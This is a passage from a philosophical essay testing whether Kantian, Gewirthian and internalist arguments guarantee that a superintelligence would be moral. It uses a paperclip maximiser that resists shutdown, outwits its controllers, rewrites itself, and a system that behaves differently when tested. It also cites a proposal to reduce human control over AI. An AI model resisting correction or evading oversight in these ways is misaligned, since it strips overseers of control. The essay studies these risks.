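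An egoist can accept all this and add that her humanity matters to her and other people's matters to them. Korsgaard thought that appeals to consistency, such as Alan Gewirth's, were not enough to refute the egoist. She turned to Ludwig Wittgenstein's argument that there cannot be a language that only one person could understand. To mean something by a word, a person has to be able to use it wrongly, so meaning involves a rule, and a rule that binds one person could bind another. She thought reasons work the same way. If a stranger asks the man tormenting her how he would like it if someone did that to him, he realises that he would resent it and would think that person obliged to stop. He can carry on, but he now has a reason to stop. To escape that reason, he would have to hear her words as mere noise, which nobody can do with a language they know.

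In *Self-Constitution* (2009), Korsgaard argued that an action has to come from the agent as a whole, whereas a sneeze comes only from something in the agent. Agents therefore have to unify themselves by acting on principles. If someone decides to do something just this once, without accepting that she would have the same reason in a similar case, nothing distinguishes her from the impulse that happened to move her. On this account, agents make themselves agents by following the categorical imperative, and someone who acts badly is unifying herself badly.

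A paperclip maximiser is highly unified. All its choices follow from one principle, which it would apply in every similar case. Plato, on whom Korsgaard drew, ranked the tyrant's soul lowest because a single desire has enslaved the rest of it. That reason does not apply to the maximiser, which has no other part for its goal to enslave.

### Other people's reasons

The last step of Korsgaard's argument requires the machine to treat other people's reasons as reasons for itself, which takes more than understanding what they say. If a woman begs the maximiser to spare her, it can understand her words better than most people would, know that she regards her death as a reason to stop, and predict what she will do to prevent it, all without treating her reason as a reason for it to stop. Similarly, a chess player can see exactly why her opponent wants to save his queen and still take it. Perhaps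 chess players have agreed to compete, but a general who reads the enemy's intercepted orders has made no such agreement, and he can understand them without adopting the enemy's reasons.

If Wittgenstein was right, reasons cannot be private in the sense that nobody else could understand them. The egoist means that reasons are private in a different sense, that they have force only for the person who has them. Korsgaard used ordinary conversation to support the step from rejecting the first kind of privacy to rejecting the second. When a student and a teacher look for a time to meet, they seem to reason together towards a shared decision. On the egoist's account, each consults private interests and announces the result, and they stop when the announcements happen to match. Korsgaard is surely right about most teachers and students, but the egoist's account accurately describes a maximiser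 negotiating for steel.

The stranger's question is also unlikely to influence the machine. It would resist attempts to melt it down, because that would usually mean fewer paperclips, but it need not resent them or think that anyone was obliged to stop. Korsgaard granted that the question has no effect on someone who cannot see herself as one person among others who are equally real. She added that this never really happens, which may be nearly true among people.

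The machine could also reject an earlier step in the argument, since it values paperclips and values itself only as a means to them. A Kantian may reply that paperclips are not valuable in themselves, so their value must come from the machine's choice, and the machine must value itself as the source of that value. But a machine can pursue paperclips without thinking them valuable at all. It may well examine its own goals, as a programmer examines code, and ask whether changing them would lead to more paperclips. Korsgaard meant a more demanding kind of reflection, in which an agent asks whether a goal is worth pursuing without assuming that goal in its answer. The programmer's kind is obviously useful to an intelligent machine, but it is much less clear why the machine would need Korsgaard's.

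A machine that accepted the whole argument would still not have every concern that Korsgaard thought people should have. She extended the argument to animals by saying that people share an animal nature with them and have to value that too. A machine has no animal nature, so it would lack her reason for caring about an animal's pain.

Many philosophers doubt the derivation for reasons unrelated to machines. Samuel, in *Toward a Post-Kantian Constructivism*, reports a general view that Kantians have failed to derive substantive morality from a conception of agency thin enough to be uncontroversial. He thinks this was never the right aim, and that Kantians should instead explain the grip that norms have on people. Morality would follow more easily from a conception of agency that included sympathy or a need for recognition, but there would be less reason to expect a superintelligence to be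 that kind of agent.

### Enoch's shmagent and Ferrero's reply

David Enoch objected in 2006 that the strategy fails even if the derivation succeeds. In a speech quoted by Ferrero, Enoch gives voice to a "shmagent", a being very like an agent but without the aim that constitutivists think all agents have. When a follower of Korsgaard points out that nobody can act without aiming at self-constitution, the shmagent asks why it should act, and adds, "I am perfectly happy being a shmagent". Enoch argued that the norms of agency give reasons only to someone who has a reason to be an agent, just as the rules of chess give reasons only to someone who has a reason to play, and that this further reason has to come from somewhere else. Constitutivists cannot just assume such a reason, because they had promised to explain where all reasons come from.

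The objection applies whichever aim constitutivists choose, since one can always imagine a being without that aim. Looking for a larger activity that includes both agents and shmagents does not help either. Ferrero calls this activity "uberagency" and points out that one could then imagine a being indifferent to it, and so on without end.

Ferrero replies that agency differs from chess in two ways. First, every other activity involves agency, so a person who gives up chess for gardening exercises her agency in both and in the decision to switch. Second, she cannot ask whether to be an agent without already being one, because weighing reasons is what agents do, whereas she can ask whether to play chess without playing it. A shmagent who argues with a constitutivist is therefore already exercising agency. Ferrero allows that people can stop being agents by falling asleep, or deliberately by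 suicide. But someone deciding whether to kill herself is still weighing reasons, and if she decided to do it, she would have to remain an agent until she had carried out her plan.

When Enoch returned to the subject in *Shmagency revisited* (2011), constitutivism seemed to him to be gaining ground. His main answer to replies like Ferrero's was that an activity can be inescapable without having any authority. Someone who could not stop playing chess would not thereby have a reason to win. She might make moves without caring about the result, or try to lose quickly. Enoch also argued that agents can raise the objection themselves, without a shmagent to voice it. If constitutivists have no answer, it makes no difference that agents raised it.

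Ferrero seems right that nobody can argue their way out of agency, but Enoch also seems right that this does not show why anyone should care about its norms. In his reply, Ferrero did not try to derive moral norms from agency, and he allowed that agents who examined agency might not endorse it. His argument is also about what people can coherently say in a debate, and a machine could be dangerous even if it could not defend its position in one.

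### Building a shmagent

The exchange concerns beings who are already agents, and Ferrero's kind of inescapability does not limit what engineers can choose to build. Ferrero himself describes agency as "ontologically optional", meaning that things indifferent to it can exist, and adds that even human organisms need not be rational agents. His examples include the "wanton", a creature that never asks whether to act on its desires. He thinks such beings do not threaten constitutivism, since they take no part in the practice of giving reasons. This is a reasonable defence of the theory, but a machine that is indifferent to reasons may still be able to build factories.

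If constitutivism is true, the engineers, as agents, have a moral reason not to build a dangerous shmagent, but that reason doesn't apply to the thing they build. They could also build one by accident. Ferrero describes agency as the capacity to shape one's conduct in response to reasons as one appreciates them, and to ask for reasons and give them. A company will quickly find out if its product plans badly, but it may never find out whether the product appreciates reasons or only produces them on request.

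A machine could also stop being an agent more easily than a person can. A person would have to sleep, take drugs or die, whereas a machine might edit its own files or build a successor of a different kind. It would still be an agent until the edit was complete, so on Ferrero's account it would look for a good reason before starting. Constitutivists can say that a fully rational agent would never find one. But a slightly less rational machine might make the edit anyway, and afterwards it would have no standards by which to judge the edit a mistake.

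A better argument for constitutivists is that nothing could be superintelligent without being a full agent. Korsgaard reasoned that alien scientists must face normative problems much like human ones, because in investigating the world they have asked themselves what they ought to believe and decided that the question is worth pursuing. A superintelligence would be a scientist in this sense. It would have to assess its evidence, and perhaps it could not do that without some grasp of the difference between good and bad reasons for belief. But it could decide that a question was worth pursuing because the answer would help it make paperclips. Its research would then follow norms for belief without requiring it to ask whether paperclips were worth making.

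Recent work on constitutivism gives some support to this division. A thesis from St Andrews, *Kantian constitutivism and the limits of agency* (2025), recommends that some constitutivists stop speaking of one unified capacity for rational agency and speak instead of several, each with its own function. If these capacities are separable, engineers may be able to build the capacity to plan without the capacity to question ends. *Agency as Normative Kind* (2025), by contrast, argues that constitutivism collapses into Aristotelianism, which derives the standards for a thing from the kind of thing it is. This raises a difficulty for artefacts, because their makers largely decide what kind of thing they are. By the standards for paperclip maximisers, a machine that makes a great many paperclips is a good one. A constitutivist would have to show that the standards for agents also apply to the machine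 and take priority.

### Defective agents

Constitutivists also have trouble explaining how anyone ever does wrong. If obeying the moral law is part of what it is to act, a murderer has failed to act rather than acted wrongly, and there is nobody to blame. In *Korsgaard's Constitutivism and the Possibility of Bad Action*, Pauer-Studer (2017) defends views like Korsgaard's against this objection by distinguishing constitutive rules, such as those of chess, without which the game would not exist, from regulative rules, such as table manners, which govern something people would do anyway. Pauer-Studer applies this distinction to the categorical imperative and concludes that an autonomous agent can violate it.

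A solution of this kind lets the murderer count as an agent, but it also lets the maximiser count as one. If agents can violate the moral law, an immoral superintelligence would be a defective agent, and constitutivism does not rule out its existence. A constitutivist could instead insist that agents cannot violate the moral law. An immoral superintelligence would then not be an agent, but it would still outwit the people trying to control it and build its factories. It would also still count as superintelligent, because Chalmers defined superintelligence by behaviour.

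Ferrero's rough outline of constitutivism allows a compromise in which only a *systematic* failure to follow the norms amounts to a loss of agency, so occasional wrongdoers remain agents. But the maximiser fails systematically, so the compromise only reclassifies it as a non-agent. A machine that behaved well for years and then did one terrible thing would still count as an agent, and if it was powerful enough, that one act might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

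The dilemma would matter less if immorality made agents ineffective as well as defective, because immoral machines would then stay weak. Plato argued that thieves who were unjust even to one another could not carry out a robbery, and that injustice among the parts of a soul has a similar effect. Korsgaard took up the comparison. But the thieves need justice only among themselves, and the parts of a machine can cooperate perfectly in robbing everyone else. Whether a thing meets the standard for its kind also doesn't settle what to do about it. A defective agent could be as lethal as a perfect knife, and Ferrero notes that people may have conclusive reason to destroy even a perfect knife if someone could use it to kill.

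Korsgaard borrowed a distinction between authority and power from the eighteenth-century bishop Joseph Butler. Reflection has authority over people who reflect because they accept that they ought to do what it recommends. It does not always have the power to make them do it, and when it fails they feel guilt or regret. If Korsgaard's argument succeeds, it shows that the moral law has authority over every reflective agent. People who live with a superintelligence need the law to have power over it too, and the argument leaves open whether judging an act to be required supplies any motive to do it.

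A holy will always acts on the principles that have authority over it, so constitutivists can still defend the premise that a *fully* rational system is fully moral by saying that full rationality is flawless agency and that the maximiser has a flaw. But this makes the other premise, that more intelligent systems tend to be more rational, harder to defend. It now has to mean that as machines become more intelligent they lose their moral defects as well as their errors of calculation, and constitutivism gives no reason to expect this.

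### Kantian ideas in recent work on AI

Some recent philosophers have applied Kant's ethics to artificial agents while relying on much less of his theory. Sanwoolu argues that even if AI does not meet Kant's standards for moral agency, people can align it with Kantian principles by using the universal law test to choose the maxims that govern its actions. This avoids the problem of the maximiser that wills a world of paperclips, because the people running the test supply the will. However, the machine then gets its law from outside, which is the opposite of what Kant meant by autonomy.

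Kant distinguished acting in conformity with duty from acting out of duty, and *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) starts from his related contrast between legality and morality. In its account, legal agency concerns the external conditions under which entities interact, while moral agency concerns their internal motives. People might be content with a superintelligence that had only legality, but it would be no more reliable than a Humean machine that had signed one of Hanson's contracts.

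*Artificial Persons* (2026) discusses the capacity to form judgements and restrain one's actions in light of a wide range of moral norms. It claims that AI systems can discuss the main moral theories well enough to pass a graduate examination, and can govern their behaviour by long, complex constitutional documents. Its argument does not require any present system to have the full capacity. It also warns that a sophisticated system might recognise a test and behave differently outside it. Even the full capacity would not guarantee good behaviour, since Pauer-Studer's autonomous wrongdoer has it.

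Constitutivism would be most useful to Mossakowski and Grass (2026), in *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem*. They think that a general AI might become a subject with moral status, and that strategies based on human control and containment therefore fall short. Building on Alan Turing's idea of "child machines", they propose that people raise such an AI as parents, supporting its autonomy and gradually reducing their control. If constitutivism were true of machines, the parents could rely partly on the AI's reason, because an autonomous machine would already be subject to the moral law. Otherwise the result would depend almost entirely on the upbringing, and unlike most human children, the AI might not start out caring what its parents think.

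## Gewirth's argument from agency to rights, applied to artificial agents

The American philosopher Alan Gewirth, unlike Korsgaard, thought that consistency alone could refute an egoist. In *Reason and Morality* (1978) he argued that anyone who acts for a purpose and denies that other agents have rights contradicts himself. He assumed less than Kant or Korsgaard, since his agent need not have a will free of its desires or begin by valuing its own humanity.

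András Kornai, a computational linguist in Budapest, applied Gewirth's argument to AI while the debate was going on. The Oxford researcher Stuart Armstrong defended the orthogonality thesis in *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013) partly because he found it surprisingly common for people to argue that any sufficiently intelligent being would behave morally. Kornai was his first example.

### Kornai's proposal

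Kornai presented his proposal in Oxford in December 2012, at a conference on the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), and later published it as *Bounding the impact of AGI* (Kornai 2014). He claimed that Gewirth's argument compels a machine at least as autonomous and rational as a human being to behave morally, provided that someone can prove the argument formally.

Kornai used "autonomy" to mean the ability to act voluntarily for a purpose, and "rationality" to mean the ability to reason about the consequences of one's own and others' actions. The latter is close to instrumental rationality, so he avoids Chalmers's worry that Kant relied on a special kind of rationality that already includes morality. A paperclip maximiser is highly rational in Kornai's sense. He said that Gewirth's argument, if free of error, would trump the orthogonality thesis for every machine able to understand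 the argument. Müller's editorial to the journal issue, *Risks of general artificial intelligence* (2014), summarised the proposal more cautiously, as the claim that such a machine will come to understand what is moral, whereas Kornai had said that it would also behave accordingly.

Kornai wanted a mathematical guarantee that machines would follow a moral principle, and thought that nothing weaker would be safe enough. It would be as certain as the impossibility of squaring the circle with ruler and compass, which holds for any machine, whatever its goals or design. He put natural mass extinctions at about one in 100 million years, and assumed that a processor at the physical limit of speed performs at most 10⁵⁶ logical operations a year. To be no more dangerous than nature, such a machine could make a fatal error at most once in 10⁶⁴ operations. Kornai ruled out physical safeguards because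 physicists know even the best-measured quantities to only about 12 digits. A web forum discussion of the conference version, headed *Bounding the impact of AGI*, covered this arithmetic but did not mention Gewirth.

Kornai wanted the principle only to prevent catastrophe, and did not expect it to preserve everything people value or to determine what a machine should do in every situation.

### From purposes to rights

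Gewirth's agent speaks in the first person:

1. I act, or intend to act, voluntarily for some purpose.
2. So I regard that purpose as good.
3. I need freedom and well-being to achieve any purpose at all.
4. So I must regard my freedom and well-being as necessary goods.
5. So I must claim a right to them, which means holding that other agents ought not to interfere with them.
6. My sufficient reason for claiming this right is that I am an agent with purposes.
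7. So I must accept that every agent with purposes has the same right.

Gewirth called the result the Principle of Generic Consistency. It requires agents to act in accord with the generic rights of those their actions affect, as well as their own. These are the rights to freedom and well-being, which he considered generic features of successful action. Freedom means controlling one's behaviour by unforced choice, both now and over the long run, so a prisoner lacks much of it even when he is not physically restrained. Well-being covers the other conditions of successful action, from life and physical integrity to education.

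"Good" here means only that an agent values something enough to act for it. A pickpocket regards taking a wallet as good in this sense. Gewirth claimed only that the pickpocket must think the theft is good, not that it is. He called this way of arguing dialectical, in the old sense of a dialogue in which one person draws out what the other has already accepted. Each step is a claim about what an agent must judge from its own standpoint. In an article on human rights, the legal philosopher Deryck Beyleveld, who defended Gewirth at book length in 1991, calls a principle "dialectically necessary" if agents who reject it contradict the claim that they are agents.

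If Gewirth's argument works, it shows that every agent has to accept that people have rights, but it does not show directly that they have them. This should suit someone worried about a superintelligence, because a moral fact would protect nobody if the machine ignored it, while what the machine accepts may affect what it does.

### The argument from a paperclip maximiser's standpoint

The maximiser certainly pursues a purpose, but it is less clear that it acts voluntarily. Its designers chose its final goal, though it chooses between factories for itself. Kornai sometimes set a low standard for agency, writing that any machine capable of nondeterministic computation, in which the program leaves some steps open, has the essential features of agency. But he also wrote that something with a compulsion too strong for it to override is only an instrument, and that its creator is responsible for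 what it does. If the maximiser cannot override its goal, it is an instrument by this second standard. Gewirth's argument then does not apply to it, and holding its creator responsible would not make people any safer.

Suppose the maximiser does count as an agent. It values paperclips in the thin sense, so it regards making them as good. It also needs something like freedom and well-being, since it cannot run its factories if someone cuts off its power or locks it in a box. Kornai pointed out that Gewirth had deduced that agents with very different final goals will want some of the same means, a result AI theorists later reached in their own way.

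The paperclip maximiser complicates Gewirth's argument because its goal is for paperclips to exist, whoever makes them. If it could build a better maximiser out of its own parts, it would give up its freedom and well-being at once. It needs both for whatever it achieves by its own action, but its goal may not always require it to act. Gewirth could reply that it is an agent until its successor takes over and has to value the conditions of its agency until then, which is probably long enough for his argument.

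The argument fails at the step where the machine must claim a right. The machine has good reason to prevent people from switching it off, but, as with Korsgaard's argument, it need not think that they are obliged to leave it on. The maximiser can regard people as a climber regards the weather, as causes that help or hinder its plans but have no obligations to it.

### Needing something and having a right to it

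Philosophers raised this objection long before anyone applied Gewirth's argument to machines. In *After Virtue* (1981), Alasdair MacIntyre accepted that agents need some freedom and well-being but denied that they must therefore claim a right to them. *If You Can Understand This Essay, Then You Have Moral Rights*, written by a convert to Gewirth's argument, argues that MacIntyre rejected a position Gewirth did not hold. This reply is fair if MacIntyre meant that needs do not create rights, because Gewirth said only that an agent has to *claim* the right. But one can still ask why needing something should require an agent to claim a right to it.

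In a response to other critics, Gewirth restated his view that an agent must hold "on pain of contradiction" that it has these rights. According to Gewirth, if an agent denies that others ought not to interfere with its freedom, it accepts that they may interfere, which contradicts its own belief that it must have its freedom.

An escaped prisoner of war seems to believe without difficulty both that he must get away and that the guards may look for him. Gewirth can answer that the prisoner has switched to the laws of war, when he should be judging by his own purposes, which require that the guards not look for him. Gewirth did think that the right is only prudential when the agent first claims it and becomes moral when the agent extends it to everyone.

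The maximiser can accept a prudential right of this kind. It is true that, by the standard of making paperclips, people ought not to switch it off, but this gives them no reason to leave it on unless they care about paperclips. The right that the machine has to claim is therefore much weaker than it sounds, which creates a problem when Gewirth extends it to others.

Beyleveld divided the argument into three stages to make it easier to follow. At the end of the first stage, the agent accepts only that she ought to defend the conditions of her agency against interference. The maximiser would readily agree. But this is a duty the agent has to herself, and Beyleveld still has to derive from it a duty for other agents.

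### What the computer proof established

Kornai had asked for a formal proof, and Fuenmayor and Benzmüller produced one in *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories* (2019). They translated Gewirth's argument into a formal language and used a proof assistant, a program that checks each inference, to derive the conclusion that every purposive agent has a claim right to its freedom and well-being. An ordinary laptop can verify the whole proof in under a second.

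They could do this only by adding three premises that they had not found in Gewirth's original argument. The first is that if an agent necessarily regards something as good, and it is possible, then it ought to be so. The second is that if something ought to be so, it ought to be possible. The third is that somebody interferes with a thing exactly when it cannot come about. With these premises, the right follows from the need in three steps. My freedom is necessarily good to me, so it ought to exist. It therefore ought to be possible, so nobody ought to interfere with it.

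The argument depends mostly on the premise about goodness, which is the one MacIntyre or a maximiser would reject. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller describe the obligation in it as instrumental and as holding from the agent's perspective, but their symbol for obligation doesn't show whose obligation it is. This turns "I need this, so by my standards it ought to be so" into "it ought to be so", which is what the sceptic doubted. The premise about interference also has the odd implication that if a disease makes someone's well-being impossible, somebody must be interfering.

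Fuenmayor and Benzmüller did not set out to defend Gewirth, and their work is valuable partly because it makes these premises explicit. It gives less support to Kornai's hope for a guarantee. Proof assistants can make logical errors extremely rare, but the conclusion is no more certain than the premises, and nobody has grounds to say that the premise about goodness has less than a 1 in 10⁶⁴ chance of being false.

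### My reasons and yours

Suppose that the maximiser does claim a right to its freedom. Gewirth's argument then requires it to grant the same right to people. The machine might try to avoid this by saying that it has the right because its serial number ends in 7. Gewirth has a good reply. The machine had to claim the right simply because it is an agent with purposes, and would have had to claim it with any other serial number, so the serial number cannot be its reason. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)* gives the same ground for extending the right: being an agent with purposes she wants to realise justifies the agent's claim, and other agents are equally agents with such purposes.

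A cleverer maximiser would answer Gewirth as the egoist answered Korsgaard, without appealing to its serial number. It accepted only that, by the standard of its own purposes, others ought not to interfere with it. Consistency then requires it to accept that, by the standard of a woman's purposes, it ought not to interfere with her, but it can accept this without contradiction and still kill her.

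Gewirth's argument works much better if the right is an ordinary one, which gives other agents a reason to respect it whatever their own purposes are. A machine that claimed such a right merely because it is an agent would be inconsistent if it denied the same right to people. But the maximiser's needs do not force it to claim such a right. Gewirth seems to need a weaker right, which gives others no such reason, when the agent makes its claim, and the ordinary right when it extends the claim to everyone. Korsgaard tried to solve the same problem by arguing that reasons are public.

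### Whether a machine would recognise people as agents

A machine that respected the rights of all agents would respect people's rights only if it recognised people as agents. Kornai asked what would stop it from putting humanity in the same category as earthworms, which few people mind using as bait, or goldfish, which people could treat as automata if they believed that goldfish remember only the last three seconds. He suggested that people could behave better towards one another, or that designers could build the ability to recognise agents so deeply into machines that no machine would want to remove it. He also suggested that somebody might prove that every agent ought to have this ability, but he did not claim to have such a proof.

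In their formal version of the argument, Fuenmayor and Benzmüller assume that being a purposive agent is an essential property, and deduce that anyone who is an agent from their own point of view is also an agent from everyone else's. This settles who is an agent, but it removes the problem too easily because it does not explain how a machine would recognize one.

Kornai may have worried too much about whether a machine would recognize people as agents. A machine that plans against people has to predict that they will form plans and change them, and it can hardly do this while believing that they have no purposes. The danger is rather that it might set a stricter standard for agency than people would like, perhaps excluding anything that takes a whole second to form an intention.

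### Agents that contradict themselves

If every step of Gewirth's argument is sound and a paperclip maximiser still turns people into paperclips, it is being inconsistent, and it may even know this. Kornai himself called the pain of contradiction "relatively mild" and observed that agents contradict themselves all the time, as when someone thinks "I know I shouldn't, but" before a slice of cheesecake. He also cited Robert Nozick's point that a philosopher can offer only rational reasons for being rational.

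No machine can square the circle, whatever it believes, but a machine may succeed in violating the Principle of Generic Consistency, as people do every day. This weakens the comparison between the principle and a theorem of geometry, because Gewirth's conclusion limits what a machine can consistently think about its actions but not what it can do.

Beyleveld's answer to the inconsistent agent is that it cannot be rational to act in a way one cannot coherently conceive of acting. *Transcendental Arguments for a Categorical Imperative as Arguments from Agential Self-Understanding*, by Beyleveld, defends this approach against Enoch. It treats morality as a requirement on how agents understand themselves, so an agent that breaks the requirement has misunderstood what it is. This may fully answer someone who asks whether wrongdoing is rational, but an agent could misunderstand itself in this way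 and still be able to run a factory.

Kornai thought that reflective agents can override their compulsions, but this does not ensure that they will. He therefore relied on other machines to restrain those that do not. E. J. Bond had complained that Gewirth turns wickedness into "a kind of intellectual incompetence". Kornai replied that this was the point, because more competent machines would then restrain less competent ones.

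Kornai needed another theorem to show that the more competent machines would also have to be moral. He hoped to show that any system of logic that could prove more than the system containing Gewirth's argument would also prove that argument. Machines that reasoned well enough to outcompete the others could then derive the Principle of Generic Consistency, and the machines that respected it would have an evolutionary advantage. Kornai called these remarks speculative and did not prove the theorem. Without it, he wrote, formalising Gewirth amounts to studying how to design machines that will submit to ethical reasoning voluntarily.

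Kornai thus discussed the problem of the unmoved agent at length but did not solve it. The missing theorem would show only that the strongest reasoners can derive the principle, and a maximiser could derive it without acting on it. Kornai obscured this difficulty by defining "convinces" so that one agent convinces another only if the second also lets the conclusion guide its future actions, which rules out an agent that is convinced but unmoved. He also said that the bound applies even to a single dominant machine, but in that case, when people would most need his enforcers, nothing more powerful would exist to restrain the machine.

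Nine years later, Kornai, Bukatin and Zombori (2023) returned to the proposal in *Safety without alignment*. They argued that a machine's alignment with human values may fade as it develops, while its rationality can only increase, so a safeguard that depends on rationality should grow stronger with time. They welcomed the formal proof but described much of their own programme as a research plan. They also addressed Hume's view. In their design, one part of a machine reasons by deduction and another pursues goals, and somebody has to decide which part controls the other. In humans, an older part of the brain prevents suicide by holding one's breath, yet people do volunteer for dangerous missions on principle. Kornai and colleagues thought that a moral machine might need a principle such as Gewirth's to override its drives. If designers have to give the principle this power, it does not come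 from the machine's intelligence. They proposed to experiment with different designs in a closed environment where the machines can only prove theorems.

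## Whether knowing what is right supplies a motive to do it

Motivational internalists think that a moral judgement gives anyone who makes it some motive to act on it, whether or not a designer has arranged this. Danielle Bromwich, in *Motivational Internalism and the Challenge of Amoralism* (2013), imagines a man who cannot decide whether to vote. Just before the polls close, a friend convinces him that he morally ought to. He is glad to have settled the question, but he heads home to bed, saying he doesn't see why the fact that he ought to vote gives him any motive to do it. His friend would be baffled, and might well doubt that he really thinks he ought to vote.

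How much internalism can reassure people about a superintelligence depends on which version of internalism is true and on what a machine must be like to make a moral judgement.

### Versions of internalism

In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024), the philosopher Leonard Dung distinguishes stronger and weaker versions of motivational internalism. The strong version holds that, necessarily, anyone who sincerely judges that she morally ought to do something is motivated to do it. This applies without exception to every possible judge, including machines, though the motive may be very weak.

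On a conditional version of internalism, a moral judgement motivates a person only if she meets some further condition, such as being practically rational or psychologically normal. On a defeasible version, something else can defeat the motive, usually a stronger desire that outweighs it, though some philosophers also allow that depression can extinguish it. Writers use these labels differently. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006), for example, "strong internalism" is the view that a moral judgement motivates without any separate desire.

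Externalists deny that moral judgement necessarily motivates. They mostly agree that moral judgements do motivate people, but they explain this by other things that people want. The externalist David Brink pointed out that if sympathy is as deep a part of human nature as Hume thought, moral motivation can be widespread and predictable without being necessary. A machine built without sympathy might then make the same moral judgements as people and have no motive to act on them.

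Someone who hopes that intelligence will make a machine safe would want a much stronger view than any of these. J. L. Mackie attributed such a view to Plato. On his reading, Plato thought that people could trust philosopher-kings with unchecked power because anyone who knows the Form of the Good will pursue it whatever else they want. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, contemporary philosophers seem to agree that moral motives do not ordinarily override all others. On the views they do hold, a machine could have a slight motive to spare people and a far stronger one to make paperclips. Bostrom similarly observed in 2012 that, even if beliefs can motivate, a strong enough standing desire could move an agent to do anything.

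Bernard Williams defended a different kind of internalism, which concerns reasons. He held that a person has a reason to do something only if he could be motivated to do it, given the desires and other attitudes he already has. If nothing in a paperclip maximiser's present motives could lead it to spare people, Williams's view implies that it has no reason to spare them. Motivational internalists infer a motive from a moral judgement, whereas Williams concludes that there is no reason where there is no motive. His view therefore supports Hume's side of the dispute.

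### Three claims that conflict

In *The Moral Problem* (1994), the philosopher Michael Smith discussed three claims that each seem plausible but are hard to hold together:

1. Moral judgements are beliefs.
2. Necessarily, someone who judges an act to be right has some motive to do it.
3. Beliefs alone cannot motivate anyone, because motivation also requires a desire.

The first two claims together imply that some beliefs necessarily motivate the people who hold them. According to the third, a belief motivates only someone who also has a suitable desire, and it seems that a person could hold any belief without having that desire.

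Smith argued for the second claim from the way people's motives change when their moral judgments do. Suppose Jones joins protests outside an abortion clinic until Thomson persuades her that abortion is permissible. People would expect her to stop protesting, at least if she is a good and strong-willed person. Internalists can explain this easily, but externalists have to add that Jones also wants to do whatever is right. Smith objected that this desire would make good people care about their friends' welfare only because caring about it is right, which he called a fetish. Externalists such as Sigrún Svavarsdóttir replied that a person can want to be moral and also care directly about her friends, and that wanting to be moral may lead her to care about them in this way.

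Such a fetish might be good in a machine. If externalism is true, designers could try to give a superintelligence the desire to do whatever is right and leave it to work out what that is. People would probably accept a machine that was a little cold about morality. But the designers would have to supply the desire, because the machine's intelligence alone would not produce it.

The third claim is the Humean theory of motivation. Someone who believes that an antibiotic will cure her infection has no motive to take it unless she wants to be cured or has some other aim that taking it would serve. Humeans explain this by direction of fit. Beliefs are supposed to fit the world, so someone who believes there is milk in the fridge should drop that belief on finding none. Someone who wants milk isn't mistaken if the fridge is empty, and may go out and buy some. Given this difference, it is hard to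 see how one state could be both a belief and a desire. Margaret Little answered that a single state could fit the world in one respect and move a person to change it in another. A virtuous person might, in the same state, believe that someone's suffering ought to end and want it to end.

Philosophers have rejected each of the three claims. Externalists deny the second. As Finlay (2012) explains in *Metaethics*, others deny the third, either because they think beliefs can sometimes motivate by themselves or because they regard moral judgements as a further kind of attitude, partly like beliefs and partly like desires. Non-cognitivists deny the first claim and hold that moral judgements express desires or similar attitudes. This view explains very simply why moral judgements motivate, but it does not help someone who expects a machine to reason its way to goodness. If judging that killing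 is wrong partly consists of being against killing, a machine could learn every fact and still not make the judgement.

The hope for a benevolent superintelligence therefore depends on intelligence being able to reach a moral belief that motivates whoever holds it. Rejecting the Humean theory does not guarantee such a belief. Russ Shafer-Landau thinks that moral beliefs can motivate without help from a desire, but he is an externalist because he also thinks that exhaustion, depression or an overwhelming contrary impulse can stop them from doing so. A superintelligence might never be tired or depressed, but a paperclip maximiser's final goal looks very much like an overwhelming contrary impulse.

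### From moral truth to moral machines

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2018), in *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, included moral realism among four possible weaknesses in the theory that intelligence and final goals are independent. He restated this challenge three years later. With numbers, it runs:

1. There are objective moral truths.
2. Any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn what they are.
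3. Any sufficiently intelligent agent that knows them acts on them.
4. So a sufficiently intelligent machine will act morally.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, used the name "Moral Realism Tall Order" for the combination of premises that would ensure that any sufficiently intelligent being strives for the good. He was sceptical of it, remarking that it would make the universe beautifully benign. But he conceded that, if true, it would defeat most of his own case that a paperclip maximiser would keep its goal. That case assumed that a machine can have a stable final goal whatever it learns, and he admitted that this was a little circular as a reply to someone who denies it. He concluded that the Tall Order deserves some probability, which lowers the risk from superintelligence without removing it.

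The third premise goes well beyond ordinary internalism, because it requires the machine to act on what it knows to be right. Dung's version of the argument uses ordinary internalism, so it shows only that the machine would have *some* motive to be moral. To conclude that the machine would behave well, one would also have to show that this motive was stronger than its other motives.

Realists may also doubt the second premise. People usually argue about ethics by starting from convictions, such as that cruelty is wrong, and adjusting them until they fit together. A machine that started from different convictions might end up with a coherent set of false ones. Even if moral truths were easy to find, a machine might not be moved by them. Häggström imagines a machine that wants only to win at the board game Go. If "wrong" just means "forbidden by the Ten Commandments", the machine can easily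 discover that killing everyone would be wrong and still care about Go and not about the Ten Commandments. Several philosophers who think that moral facts are natural facts, including Peter Railton and Brink, are externalists for much the same reason. They hold that knowing such a fact moves a person only if she has suitable desires.

Later writers have used a similar argument online to persuade moral realists to doubt the orthogonality thesis. They say a machine that can master mathematics should also be able to see that pleasure is worth pursuing and paperclips are not. The comparison with mathematics supports the claim that the machine would know moral truths, but not that it would act on them, since discovering that 91 is not a prime number does not give a machine a new goal. One writer in *Superintelligence 9*, an online discussion of Bostrom's book, is inclined to accept a version of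 the objection from motivating beliefs. This writer still recommends proceeding for now as if the orthogonality thesis were true, because the philosophy is uncertain and the stakes are high.

Dung notes that the premises are reasonably popular among specialists. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, conducted by David Bourget and Chalmers, 65.35% of metaethicists accepted or leaned towards moral realism and 25.88% towards anti-realism, while 41.18% favoured internalism and 44.80% externalism. The argument requires both realism and internalism, but these figures do not show how many metaethicists hold both. The share would be about 27% if the views were independent, but it could be anywhere from 7% to 41%. Dung thinks it clear that realists are more likely than others to be externalists, which suggests a figure below 27%. Many internalists also accept only a conditional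 or defeasible version of the view.

### Pearce on understanding suffering

The philosopher David Pearce defended a related view in *The Biointelligence Explosion* (2012), a chapter in the collection *Singularity Hypotheses*. He argued that a mind that fully understood other minds would care about them. His argument relied on this understanding rather than on moral judgement.

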